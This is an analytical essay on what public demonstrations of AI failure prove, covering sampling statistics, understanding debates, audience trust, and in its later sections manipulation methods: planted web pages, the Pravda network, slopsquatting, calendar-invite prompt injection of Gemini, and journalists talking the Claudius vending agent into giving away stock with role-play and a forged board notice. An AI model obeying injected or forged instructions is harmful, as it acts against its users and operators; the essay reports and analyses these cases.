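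Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. The organisation used the default threshold of 80%. Amazon objected that it recommended at least 95% for police work, and later reported that a test at 99% wrongly matched no members, even against a much larger collection. The organisation replied that police could also use the default.

The dispute was about which test represents real use, and both results could be correct. The first result sounds less alarming when errors are counted per comparison. About 5% of members had a false match, but the software made more than 13 million comparisons (535 × 25,000) and was wrong in about one in 480,000. A low error rate per comparison can still put many innocent people under suspicion when police search a large collection.

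The organisation had not altered the photographs, so these errors were neither hallucinations nor evidence of brittleness. The demonstration succeeded because lawmakers could recognise the mistake without knowing how the software worked. Some of the 28, including Senator Edward Markey, wrote to Amazon's chief executive to ask for an explanation.

### Which errors an audience can see

The errors at the launches of Bard, Bing and SearchGPT were hard to notice because they looked like the right kind of answer. Bing's wrong profit margin was still a percentage, and SearchGPT's wrong festival dates were believable. Presenters had no reason to doubt these details unless they knew the facts or checked them. Reuters corrected Bard's error two days after its launch, and Brereton published his analysis of Bing six days after its launch. The crashes at the Google and Meta events were obvious immediately,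 but the presenters couldn't tell the audience what had caused them.

People who plan a demonstration of weaknesses usually avoid this problem by choosing a fact that everyone in the room already knows, such as that 9 + 10 isn't 21, that a shoe isn't a banana or that a senator isn't the man in an arrest photograph. Husk did the same when he stopped his run after a few seconds. Howell's exercise is an exception, and it took his students hours of checking rather than a minute on stage.

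Demonstrations that use obvious errors are easier to follow, but people would catch those errors anyway. A runner will ignore an absurd time, while an investor who reads, incorrectly, that Gap's operating margin was 5.9% may use the figure.

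## What one demonstration proves

Suppose a speaker asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive to the car wash, and it recommends walking. Many people in the room will reason like this:

1. The system failed here.
2. The failure is typical.
3. It comes from how the system works.
4. So the system is unreliable, or doesn't understand what it is talking about.

A live demonstration of a failure shows the audience that a system can fail, but not that it fails often. Even frequent failures can have a cause that has little to do with understanding.

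### One failure and the failure rate

A single failure refutes the claim that a system never fails. If a company promises that its chatbot never gives a wrong drug dose, one wrong dose proves the promise false, however many attempts it took.

One failure doesn't give a failure rate. If the speaker announces a single run in advance and it fails, the audience learns something, because a model that fails half the time is 25 times as likely to fail on that run as one that fails 2% of the time. But the speaker may have tried the question 200 times in private and kept a recording of one failure. If each attempt fails independently 2% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is

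1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

With a failure rate of 50%, the speaker would be practically certain to get a failure. The recording would almost certainly exist in either case, so it barely helps the audience tell the two models apart.

Social media can produce the same effect without anyone planning it. If a million people each ask one question of a chatbot that fails on one question in 10,000, about 100 will see a failure. Those people are much more likely to post the failure than the others are to post an ordinary correct answer.

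A company that wants to show a success can also choose among its attempts. If a product fails 30% of the time and the company records five takes, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998

The choice of testers matters too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts had been able to try it early but sceptics had not.

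Reporting every attempt removes selection bias, but a short series of successes still leaves the failure rate very uncertain. If a system has failure rate p, the probability that it succeeds in all n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes and no failures, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that makes this probability less than 5%.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
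|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty clean runs would impress most audiences, but they are compatible with a product that fails one customer in eight.

### Typical of what?

A model that usually gets one question wrong may still get most others right. Wunderlich asked each of 53 models the car wash question once, then ten more times. Only 11 models answered correctly the first time. In the later runs, those 11 were right 75% of the time, while the other 42 were right 6% of the time. Of those 42, 32 never got it right.

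For this question, one failure predicted further failures well, but one success predicted further successes less reliably. Perplexity's Sonar model was right in the first run and wrong in all ten later ones. In the first run it recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the later runs it made much the same argument but recommended walking.

The results don't show how often the same models fail on other questions. The car wash question became famous because models got it wrong, so it wasn't chosen at random from what people ask. Wu and colleagues went further by making some of their impossible requests harder. If a strong model detected the problem in a naturally worded request, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better.

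Repeating one question therefore serves a different purpose from trying many. A tester who runs the same prompt 20 times at temperature 0 may get almost the same reply each time. The table above is then of little use for predicting how the model will answer the next customer, who will ask something else. To estimate how often the model fails for customers, the tester needs a sample of their questions.

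### What a system can do and what it does

Everything a model writes comes from how it works, so the third step is trivially true unless the speaker names a particular cause. The speaker should also be able to predict from that cause what would prevent the failure. If a model miscounts letters because it receives tokens rather than single letters, putting hyphens between the letters should help.

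Many disputes about causes depend on the difference between competence and performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction to separate what speakers know about their language from what they say on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may garble a sentence without forgetting any grammar. A model's competence is what it can do under suitable conditions, and its performance is what it does in a particular run.

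Wu and colleagues think their models' failures are mostly failures of performance, meaning that the models have the knowledge but the numbers in the request prevent them from using it. When they asked about the relevant commonsense fact again without the misleading task, the models could often supply it. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, proposes a similar explanation. Models averaged 40% on its questions about unstated physical requirements, and its researchers attribute this to a failure to activate knowledge in context.

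Wu and colleagues' follow-up questions were limited to cases where the model had identified the problem and then complied with the request anyway, so it is unsurprising that the model could state the fact. The result may not hold where a model never raised the problem, which happened on 31% of the questions for Claude Opus 4.7.

Jo's experiment also seems to show hidden competence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly when given only the question, but it answered correctly in all 20 runs when the prompt also included a role, a structure for reasoning and details about the user. However, "drive" was the right answer in every condition, so a prompt that just made the model prefer driving would have scored equally well.

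For someone deciding whether to rely on a product, performance matters more than competence. A customer who gets a wrong answer isn't helped by the fact that a better prompt would have produced a right one. Competence matters for judging the other conclusion people draw from a failed demonstration, that the model doesn't understand.

### Do trivial failures show a lack of understanding?

Marcus and other critics think that failures on trivial variations of a problem show how a model produced its earlier successes. Someone who understands why the car has to be at the car wash will give the same answer whether the distance is 50 metres or 500. If a model's answer changes with the distance, its correct answers may have depended on the question's resemblance to its training text. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike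 understanding*, attributes human understanding to concepts, which people can apply to new situations. On that account, a model that solves a problem but fails when its details change never had the concept.

Critics have used a family puzzle as an example. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. An early GPT-4 model was tested 60 times on each version of the puzzle, with only the numbers of brothers and sisters changed. Its success rate varied widely and fell almost to zero for some numbers. The logic is the same in every version, so a model that had worked it out should not have been affected so strongly.

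The dispute sharpened in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues claimed in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean flexible, human-level competence across many fields. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people.

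Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a comparison in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. Comparing only the verdicts would not have shown this difference.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues more generally that the known process by which models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to assume understanding. This argument doesn't depend on failures, since the same process generates right and wrong answers. But the explanation is incomplete, because researchers know that a model computes a probability for each next token but can't yet explain in detail how billions of weights arrive at the right probabilities for a new maths problem. Leon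 Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, similarly says in Erika Johnson's University of California account of their essay that people built these systems without understanding why they succeeded.

Chen and colleagues' main reply to arguments from failure is that people fail too. They have false memories and biased judgement, and no one is competent at everything. If errors don't disqualify people from having general intelligence, they shouldn't disqualify machines. In Wunderlich's survey, 28.5% of people recommended walking to the car wash, but nobody concludes from this that they don't know how a car wash works.

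The comparison needs care because people who took that survey had little reason to think hard. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, trained raters chose the option that satisfied the hidden requirement 96% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the scenarios on which raters agreed, but it still suggests that many human errors on such questions come from haste. A fair test would give people and models time to think, then check whether the errors persist across many versions of the question.

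Recent successes make it harder to infer a general lack of ability from trivial failures. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard maths problems, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). A process that produces such answers can do much more than repeat familiar phrases.

A high score needs the same scrutiny as a failure. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when the software connecting it to the games was designed around OpenAI's features, and 62.7% with a neutral version. Marcus called Astra impressive and was pleased by signs that it builds explicit models of the games, but he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects it to do best where a program can check the answers, as in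 mathematics.

Models fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find very hard. Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a later version of Astra that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants.

Language models' abilities are uneven, so a few questions reveal less about a model than they would about a person. Someone who can do research mathematics can almost certainly count the letters in a word, but a model that miscounts letters may still be able to do mathematics, and one that can do mathematics may still give bad advice about a car. A trivial failure can show that a model doesn't reliably apply one idea in one kind of situation. To conclude that it lacks the idea, a tester would need to see it fail in many situations, including ones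 without misleading details. Whether a model that passed all these tests would "understand" depends partly on whether the word refers to what a system can do or to how it does it, and more demonstrations won't settle that question of meaning.

### Whether a fix reaches the cause

A company can respond to an embarrassing clip by training its next model on the question. The clip then stops working, but that could mean three different things. The model may have memorised one answer, become more cautious about every question of that kind, or learned to use the fact it had overlooked. Three sets of questions can separate these possibilities:

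| What changed | The published question | New questions of the same kind | Versions where the opposite answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Better | No change | No change |
| General caution | Better | Better | Worse |
| Repaired cause | Better | Better | Better or no change |

Timing can also rule out memorisation. The original car wash post appeared on 15 February 2026 and Wunderlich published his results four days later, so Claude Opus 4.6 and the other models that were right every time had almost certainly not trained on the post. The models that Li and colleagues tested in July may have done so, and the researchers warn that exposure to the viral question may have raised some scores. Even so, when asked about having new tyres fitted, the average model recommended driving in fewer than half of the runs. Publicity about the car wash had evidently not fixed the underlying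 weakness in most of them.

An overall score can rise even when a fix worsens the problem it was meant to solve. Li and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout to list the conditions necessary for reaching the goal before it answered. The share of 500 prompts that it answered correctly in all ten runs rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from prompts where the hidden requirement didn't apply. On the prompts where it did apply, which the instruction was supposed to help with, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

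Another instruction failed in the opposite way. When the researchers told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was missing, its accuracy on questions with a hidden requirement hardly changed. But the model applied requirements that weren't there 31 percentage points more often. Someone who tested only questions with a hidden requirement would have found the instruction harmless.

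### How audiences react to a failure

A demonstration can also teach the wrong lesson because of how people react to mistakes by machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than a human, which they called algorithm aversion. According to *Human aversion?* (2025), people penalised algorithms for errors they forgave in other people. If this applies to chatbots, one failure on stage could put an audience off a tool that would have helped them.

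Later findings are less one-sided. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes follow-up research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly. Other studies have found that people show automation bias, accepting a machine's advice too readily, or that they prefer algorithms to human judgement. People's reactions depend on the task and on how much control they have.

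Some results labeled "algorithm aversion" are weak evidence about the effects of demonstrations. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at West Point, the US military academy, rejected correct advice from an algorithm at similar rates, 45.1% and 44.4%. But the study counted every such rejection as aversion, whether or not the person had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Some participants may simply have trusted their own judgment more.

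In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the effect of seeing errors. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth to them.

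The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Actual bids fell by only $0.06, rather than $0.20. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have allowed for their own mistakes as well as the tool's, and cautious people would bid less anyway. Still, the small drop suggests that the number of failures people see affects them less than it should.

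The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. Bids were slightly lower after failures on simple diagrams, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Demonstrations often rely on very easy tasks, and the experiment gives no strong reason to think that a failure on an easy task makes people much more wary than a failure on a hard one. The experiment didn't include a human adviser who made the same mistakes, so it can't test the claim that people judge machines more harshly than humans.

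### Does seeing a hallucination help people spot the next one?

A demonstration can lower people's trust in a chatbot without improving their judgement of its answers. For example, people might accept 90% of a chatbot's true answers and 60% of its false ones before a demonstration, then 70% of the true answers and 40% of the false ones afterwards. They would be deceived less often, but only because they had become more suspicious of everything it said. If they still accepted 90% of the true answers but only 30% of the false ones, they would have become better at telling true answers from false ones.

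Studies of people's reactions to hallucinations have mostly measured trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey with open questions, 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust. Some of them had not known about hallucinations and seem to have lost trust while answering the survey, after seeing an example. Another 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for instance when making an important decision. That is closer to what a teacher would hope for, but these are people's own descriptions, and nobody tested whether they could identify a false answer.

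Hands-on experience doesn't necessarily destroy trust either. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), 193 adults wrote prompts intended to make chatbots hallucinate, then rated the replies on a scale from −1 to 1. They rated factual accuracy highest, at an average of 0.34, followed by sources they could verify at 0.18 and presentation that didn't mislead at 0.09. Müller and colleagues didn't check whether the replies were true, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the participants judged them well or had become better at judging them.

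Research suggests why a demonstration might not help much. Help from a language model made people better at checking claims, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong. A demonstration with an obvious error gives an audience no practice in detecting a convincing one. General warnings have a similar weakness. In 2026 Google argued in a German court that users of its AI-written search summaries knew not to trust them blindly. The court rejected this defence because nothing in the false summary at issue indicated that it was unreliable.

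It is therefore still unclear whether seeing one hallucination helps people spot the next. Researchers could test this by showing a hallucination to a random half of a group, then giving everyone the same mix of true and false answers. They would need to count how often people rejected true answers as well as how often they caught false ones.

### Making a demonstration informative

A demonstrator can avoid most of these problems with a few precautions:

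- Fix the inputs before the first run, or let the audience choose them.
- Run each input several times, in new conversations.
- Include a comparison input, for which the answer should either stay the same or change in a known way.
- Give the exact model version, its settings and the date.
- Report every attempt, including any that went wrong for technical reasons.

The car wash question shows what each precaution adds. In the original post, four chat assistants recommended walking, which was enough to show that popular assistants could get an easy question wrong. Wunderlich named the models, ran each one 11 times and published every run, so readers could see that most of the failures were persistent. He called the five models that were right in all ten repeat runs reliable, which goes too far because even 11 correct answers, counting the first run, leave a failure rate of up to 24% possible.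 He also had no comparison question, so a model that always recommended driving would have scored perfectly.

Li and colleagues supplied the comparison. Before testing any model on the scenarios, they also recorded a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, so readers can check that nobody replaced a scenario after seeing the results. They disclosed their departures from the plan. They relaxed a rule about how natural the wording had to sound, using only human ratings, and, under a rule set in advance, dropped Grok 4.2 because the service was too slow.

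They found that the marking also needs checking. When the language model marking the replies was given information about the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in versions where the requirement no longer applied. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it agreed with the recorded choices every time.

The full experiment would take too long on stage, but a speaker could run a small version in a few minutes. Someone in the audience picks a distance under 200 metres. The speaker displays the model's name and the date, switches off search and memory, and opens ten new conversations to ask about washing the car. The speaker then opens ten more and changes only the errand, so that the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. All 20 answers stay on the screen.

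If the model recommends walking every time, it has failed on washing the car in all ten runs, and a failure rate below 74% is unlikely for that wording and distance. If it recommends driving every time, it is right about washing the car but wrong about buying the gift card, so it may be recommending driving regardless of the errand. If it recommends driving to wash the car and walking to buy the card every time, it has passed, although a failure rate of up to 26% on either errand is still possible.

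## How manipulators use these weaknesses

A manipulator can mislead a network by changing its input, or mislead the people who rely on it. Altered images can cause classifiers to make mistakes, but language models are easier to reach because anyone can publish a web page or send an email that a model may later read. Misleading people may not require interfering with the network. For example, a company can edit a video of its product, and a politician can claim that a genuine recording is AI-made.

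There is good evidence that most of these tricks can work, but much less about how often people use them outside tests or how much harm they do.

### A false web page about hot dogs

In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain got chatbots to describe him as a champion hot dog eater. He had received a tip that people could change what ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries tell other people by publishing an article on their own websites. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he tested this by posting "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic. The article reported the results of a made-up contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the claim, and it took him about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

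A search can put a page like Germain's into the prompt, and the model then summarises it, so it does not need to invent anything. A tester who only compared the chatbots' answers with their source would have found no error. Web search made models hallucinate less in the tests by Fan and colleagues, but it also lets strangers put text into the prompt.

Germain chose an easy target. Gizmodo points out that Google's data show almost no searches for the topic, so his page had little competition. A false claim about the capital of France would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. His test shows that one person can plant a false answer on an obscure subject, but not how often such attempts succeed. According to the tip, people were also doing this all over the internet, which is plausible but doesn't establish how many.

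A chatbot could guard against such pages by looking for a second, independent source, or by warning the user that its only source was written by the person it praises. But a manipulator with enough websites can make a single source look like several independent ones.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites run from Moscow. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. Few people read them, and one site The Decoder checked had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network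 seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about 15 false stories the network had spread. It found that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its marking rules, for using obscure questions, and for counting some answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from two cities, in four separate sessions per city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and just four of those used the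 site to support a false claim.

The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search returns whatever exists. Three of their questions were about false claims that major news outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these cited Pravda. All 34 citations appeared in answers to the ten narrower questions. Five of those questions came from NewsGuard, and the other five closely matched details in Pravda's stories.

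Neither the 33% nor the 5% figure is an estimate of what ordinary users see, because both groups built their questions from known false stories. The 416 answers also came from only 13 questions, so they are weak evidence about other subjects. Results also varied by chatbot, with Gemini supporting the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, and Copilot and Grok-2 doing so in 3.8% of theirs in one of the two cities.

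The two explanations are compatible. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would affect answers to all kinds of questions, which is sensible if propaganda changes a model's weights during training. But a propaganda network trying to appear in search results does best on subjects that nobody else covers, so deliberate manipulation could also produce the pattern they found. Germain, for example, filled a data void on purpose. Lawfare likewise describes both false stories that reach chatbots because they circulate widely and deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. The evidence suggests that the network influences answers to narrow questions, but gives little reason to think that it shapes chatbots' answers in general. The chatbots in both tests are now old, so current ones may do better or worse.

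Search engines can warn users, and the chatbots connected to them, when a query has few reliable results. News organisations can cover neglected subjects before manipulators do. But search engines give these warnings inconsistently, and chatbots don't always pass doubts on to users. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the false claim, about a third treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified it as a source of disinformation.

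### Invented names that become real

Programmers usually rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A language model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation just fails. But registering an unused name is free, so in an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, someone publishes a harmful package under a name that models tend to invent. The next programmer who follows the model's suggestion then installs it.

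Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and a corrected version followed in November, after its author had checked the names against the live registries:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
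| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. In a 2024 study with the same prompts, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. The five newer models therefore do no better than GPT-4 Turbo did, although DeepSeek's open model has caught up with the commercial ones.

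The correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The earlier version had counted some correct code as wrong because a package's name in the registry can differ from its name inside a program. For example, Python programmers install "Pillow" but import it as "PIL".

All five models invented the same 104 package names, and 54 of these differ by a single edit from the name of a real package. Asking a second model often exposes a mistake that the first one repeats, but it may not expose these names as invented. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

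Churilov also looked for signs that attackers were doing this. Someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. So the attack is possible in practice, but these figures don't show how many programmers installed a harmful package because a model recommended it.

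Churilov had mistakenly put the list of shared names online for six months, which allowed a further test. Someone registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each case. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were too small for the comparison to detect a rise to less than about 10%.

Checking that a package exists before installing it catches a name the model invented only until an attacker registers that name. After that, the attacker's package passes the check. Training a model against a registry's list of real names has the same flaw, because the attacker's package will be on the list. Registries block some names, but PyPI's rules left 41 of the names on Churilov's original list available to register. A company can restrict its programmers and agents to reviewed packages, but someone then has to review every new one.

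### Instructions hidden in ordinary material

In prompt injection, a manipulator places instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack doesn't require the model to accept a false claim.

*Invitation Is All You Need*, presented by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, showed how calendar invitations could be used to manipulate Google's Gemini assistant. The researchers sent a Gemini user invitations containing instructions, which the assistant read when the user asked for a summary of upcoming events. It then switched off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler in a Tel Aviv flat without being asked. The researchers had told Google about the method months before the conference. Google said that it had added defences and that criminals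 had not used the method.

Older software can reliably block a similar attack. A programmer can mark a customer's name as data, and the database will not run it as a command even if it looks like one. A language model has no such barrier, because the company's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach it as tokens in one sequence and pass through the same layers. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore commands inside it, but this makes obedience less likely, not impossible.

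People can't always tell data from instructions either. A user may ask an assistant to read an email from a manager and do what the manager asks. The assistant then has to follow instructions in the email, but presumably should not follow one to forward the company's accounts to a stranger.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original tests of many had found attack success rates near zero. Many earlier defences against altered images had also failed against attacks adapted to them.

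An assistant is safer if the software around it limits what it can do after reading a stranger's text. The software can refuse to send messages or spend money unless the user confirms. This protects the user even if the model follows an instruction hidden in the text, but it makes the assistant slower to use, and people who see many confirmation requests may stop reading them.

People have used prompt injection outside security tests. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge the papers favourably. This is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show that the instructions changed any review.

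### Talking an agent into giving away its stock

Wall Street Journal reporters tried a different method in late 2025: they argued with an AI agent. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had installed a vending machine in the newsroom, and a version of Claude named Claudius ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. Nearly 70 journalists tried to manipulate it, according to Joanna Stern's article about the test, which To Vima republished.

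Claudius followed the rules while only a few people were in the chat. Then a reporter, Katherine Long, used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

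The second version used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had an AI manager called Seymour Cash. At first it refused discounts. Long then produced a forged document saying that the company's board had suspended the manager's authority and all profit-making. Claudius passed this on, the manager accepted it, and everything was free again.

Models often give in when a user challenges a correct answer, and in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) the same tendency cost money. The AI agent, Claudius, also had no dependable way to check who held authority. An employee at Anthropic's offices claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the AI manager. Claudius accepted this and soon announced that a human employee had been elected chief executive.

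Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice rather than a shopkeeper. Anthropic and Andon Labs also think Claudius may have lost track of its goals as the conversations grew longer. Both explanations are plausible, but the newsroom test wasn't designed to separate them. The model had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic sells, and the customers were reporters trying to break it, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary shop would do. Claudius became much better at honest business in Anthropic's offices, where most of the loss-making weeks eventually disappeared.

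Anthropic found that it helped most to have procedures that made the agent research prices and delivery times before making an offer. An AI manager was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager tripled refunds, doubled store credit, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same model as the agent, so it shared many of the agent's weaknesses. Customers would find it harder to talk their way past a minimum price enforced by ordinary software, though it would also block discounts that a human shopkeeper would sensibly allow.

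### A real video that gave a false impression

A company can mislead an audience even when its model's output contains nothing false. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person draw a duck and comment aloud as the drawing progressed. Bloomberg found that Google had actually given the model written prompts and still frames from the footage. According to Fortune, Google vice president Sissie Hsiao told a conference that the video was "completely real". She said that the prompts and responses were genuine and that the video disclosed that it had been shortened.

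She answered the charge that Google had made up the replies, but not the complaint that the model appeared to follow live speech and video, a harder task than the one it had performed. The written prompts could also contain help that viewers never saw. In one scene, Gemini appears to work out from a person's hand movements that they are playing rock, paper, scissors. Google's own post about the video shows that the model received the three hand signs together, with a hint that it was a game.

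Editing a demonstration video can hide brittleness by showing a model succeed with a carefully chosen prompt and leaving out its failure with a casual one. A company can help by publishing the exact inputs beside the video, as Google partly did, but many viewers won't read them. An unedited recording would show how fast the model responds, but the company could still have picked the best of several takes.

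Critics can mislead people in the same way, by repeating a question until the model fails and then posting the failure. A manipulator may even want to publicize such failures. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can make people distrust accurate news. A report that chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda a third of the time may therefore help the Kremlin if readers assume that rate applies to all answers.

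### Confident wording

Fluent, detailed text used to take effort, so readers reasonably treated it as a sign that the writer knew the subject. A language model can write a false account as fluently as a true one. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

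A manipulator can exploit hallucination by asking a model for a persuasive case. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Packing replies with factual claims was among the most effective methods, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The experiments measured how opinions changed after conversations people had agreed to have, so they don't show how many voters encounter such a system in a real campaign.

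Readers can't tell from a label identifying AI-written text which statements are false. In an experiment with more than 400 people, described by The Debrief, a label made correct science posts less believable and false ones more believable. This was a single experiment on social media posts, so the result may not hold for every kind of label. Steyvers and colleagues had more success when they matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, which narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy. That only works if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and a manipulator who controls the prompt can still ask the model to sound certain.

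### Dismissing real evidence as fake

A deepfake is a realistic recording or image that AI has made or altered, often to show a real person doing something they never did. Once people know that deepfakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of this lie the "liar's dividend". The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains that they expected it to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes. A public demonstration of convincing fakes could therefore help liars as well as educate the audience.

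*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the report as misinformation. The statement either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

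When the scandal was reported in writing, the two versions raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. If support follows a bell curve, that moves a person in the middle of the group to about the 57th or 58th percentile. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, 44% of people believed the scandal when the politician stayed silent, and about 36% believed it when the politician called the report false.

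Falsely claiming that a real video was fake raised support in only one of four comparisons. The video experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, when fewer people had seen a convincing deepfake. The researchers suggest in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that such claims may work better as awareness of deepfakes grows.

A later experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find an effect for video. In early 2024, 182 people recruited through German-language sites saw a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Participants rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point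 scale after the deepfake claim than after the apology.

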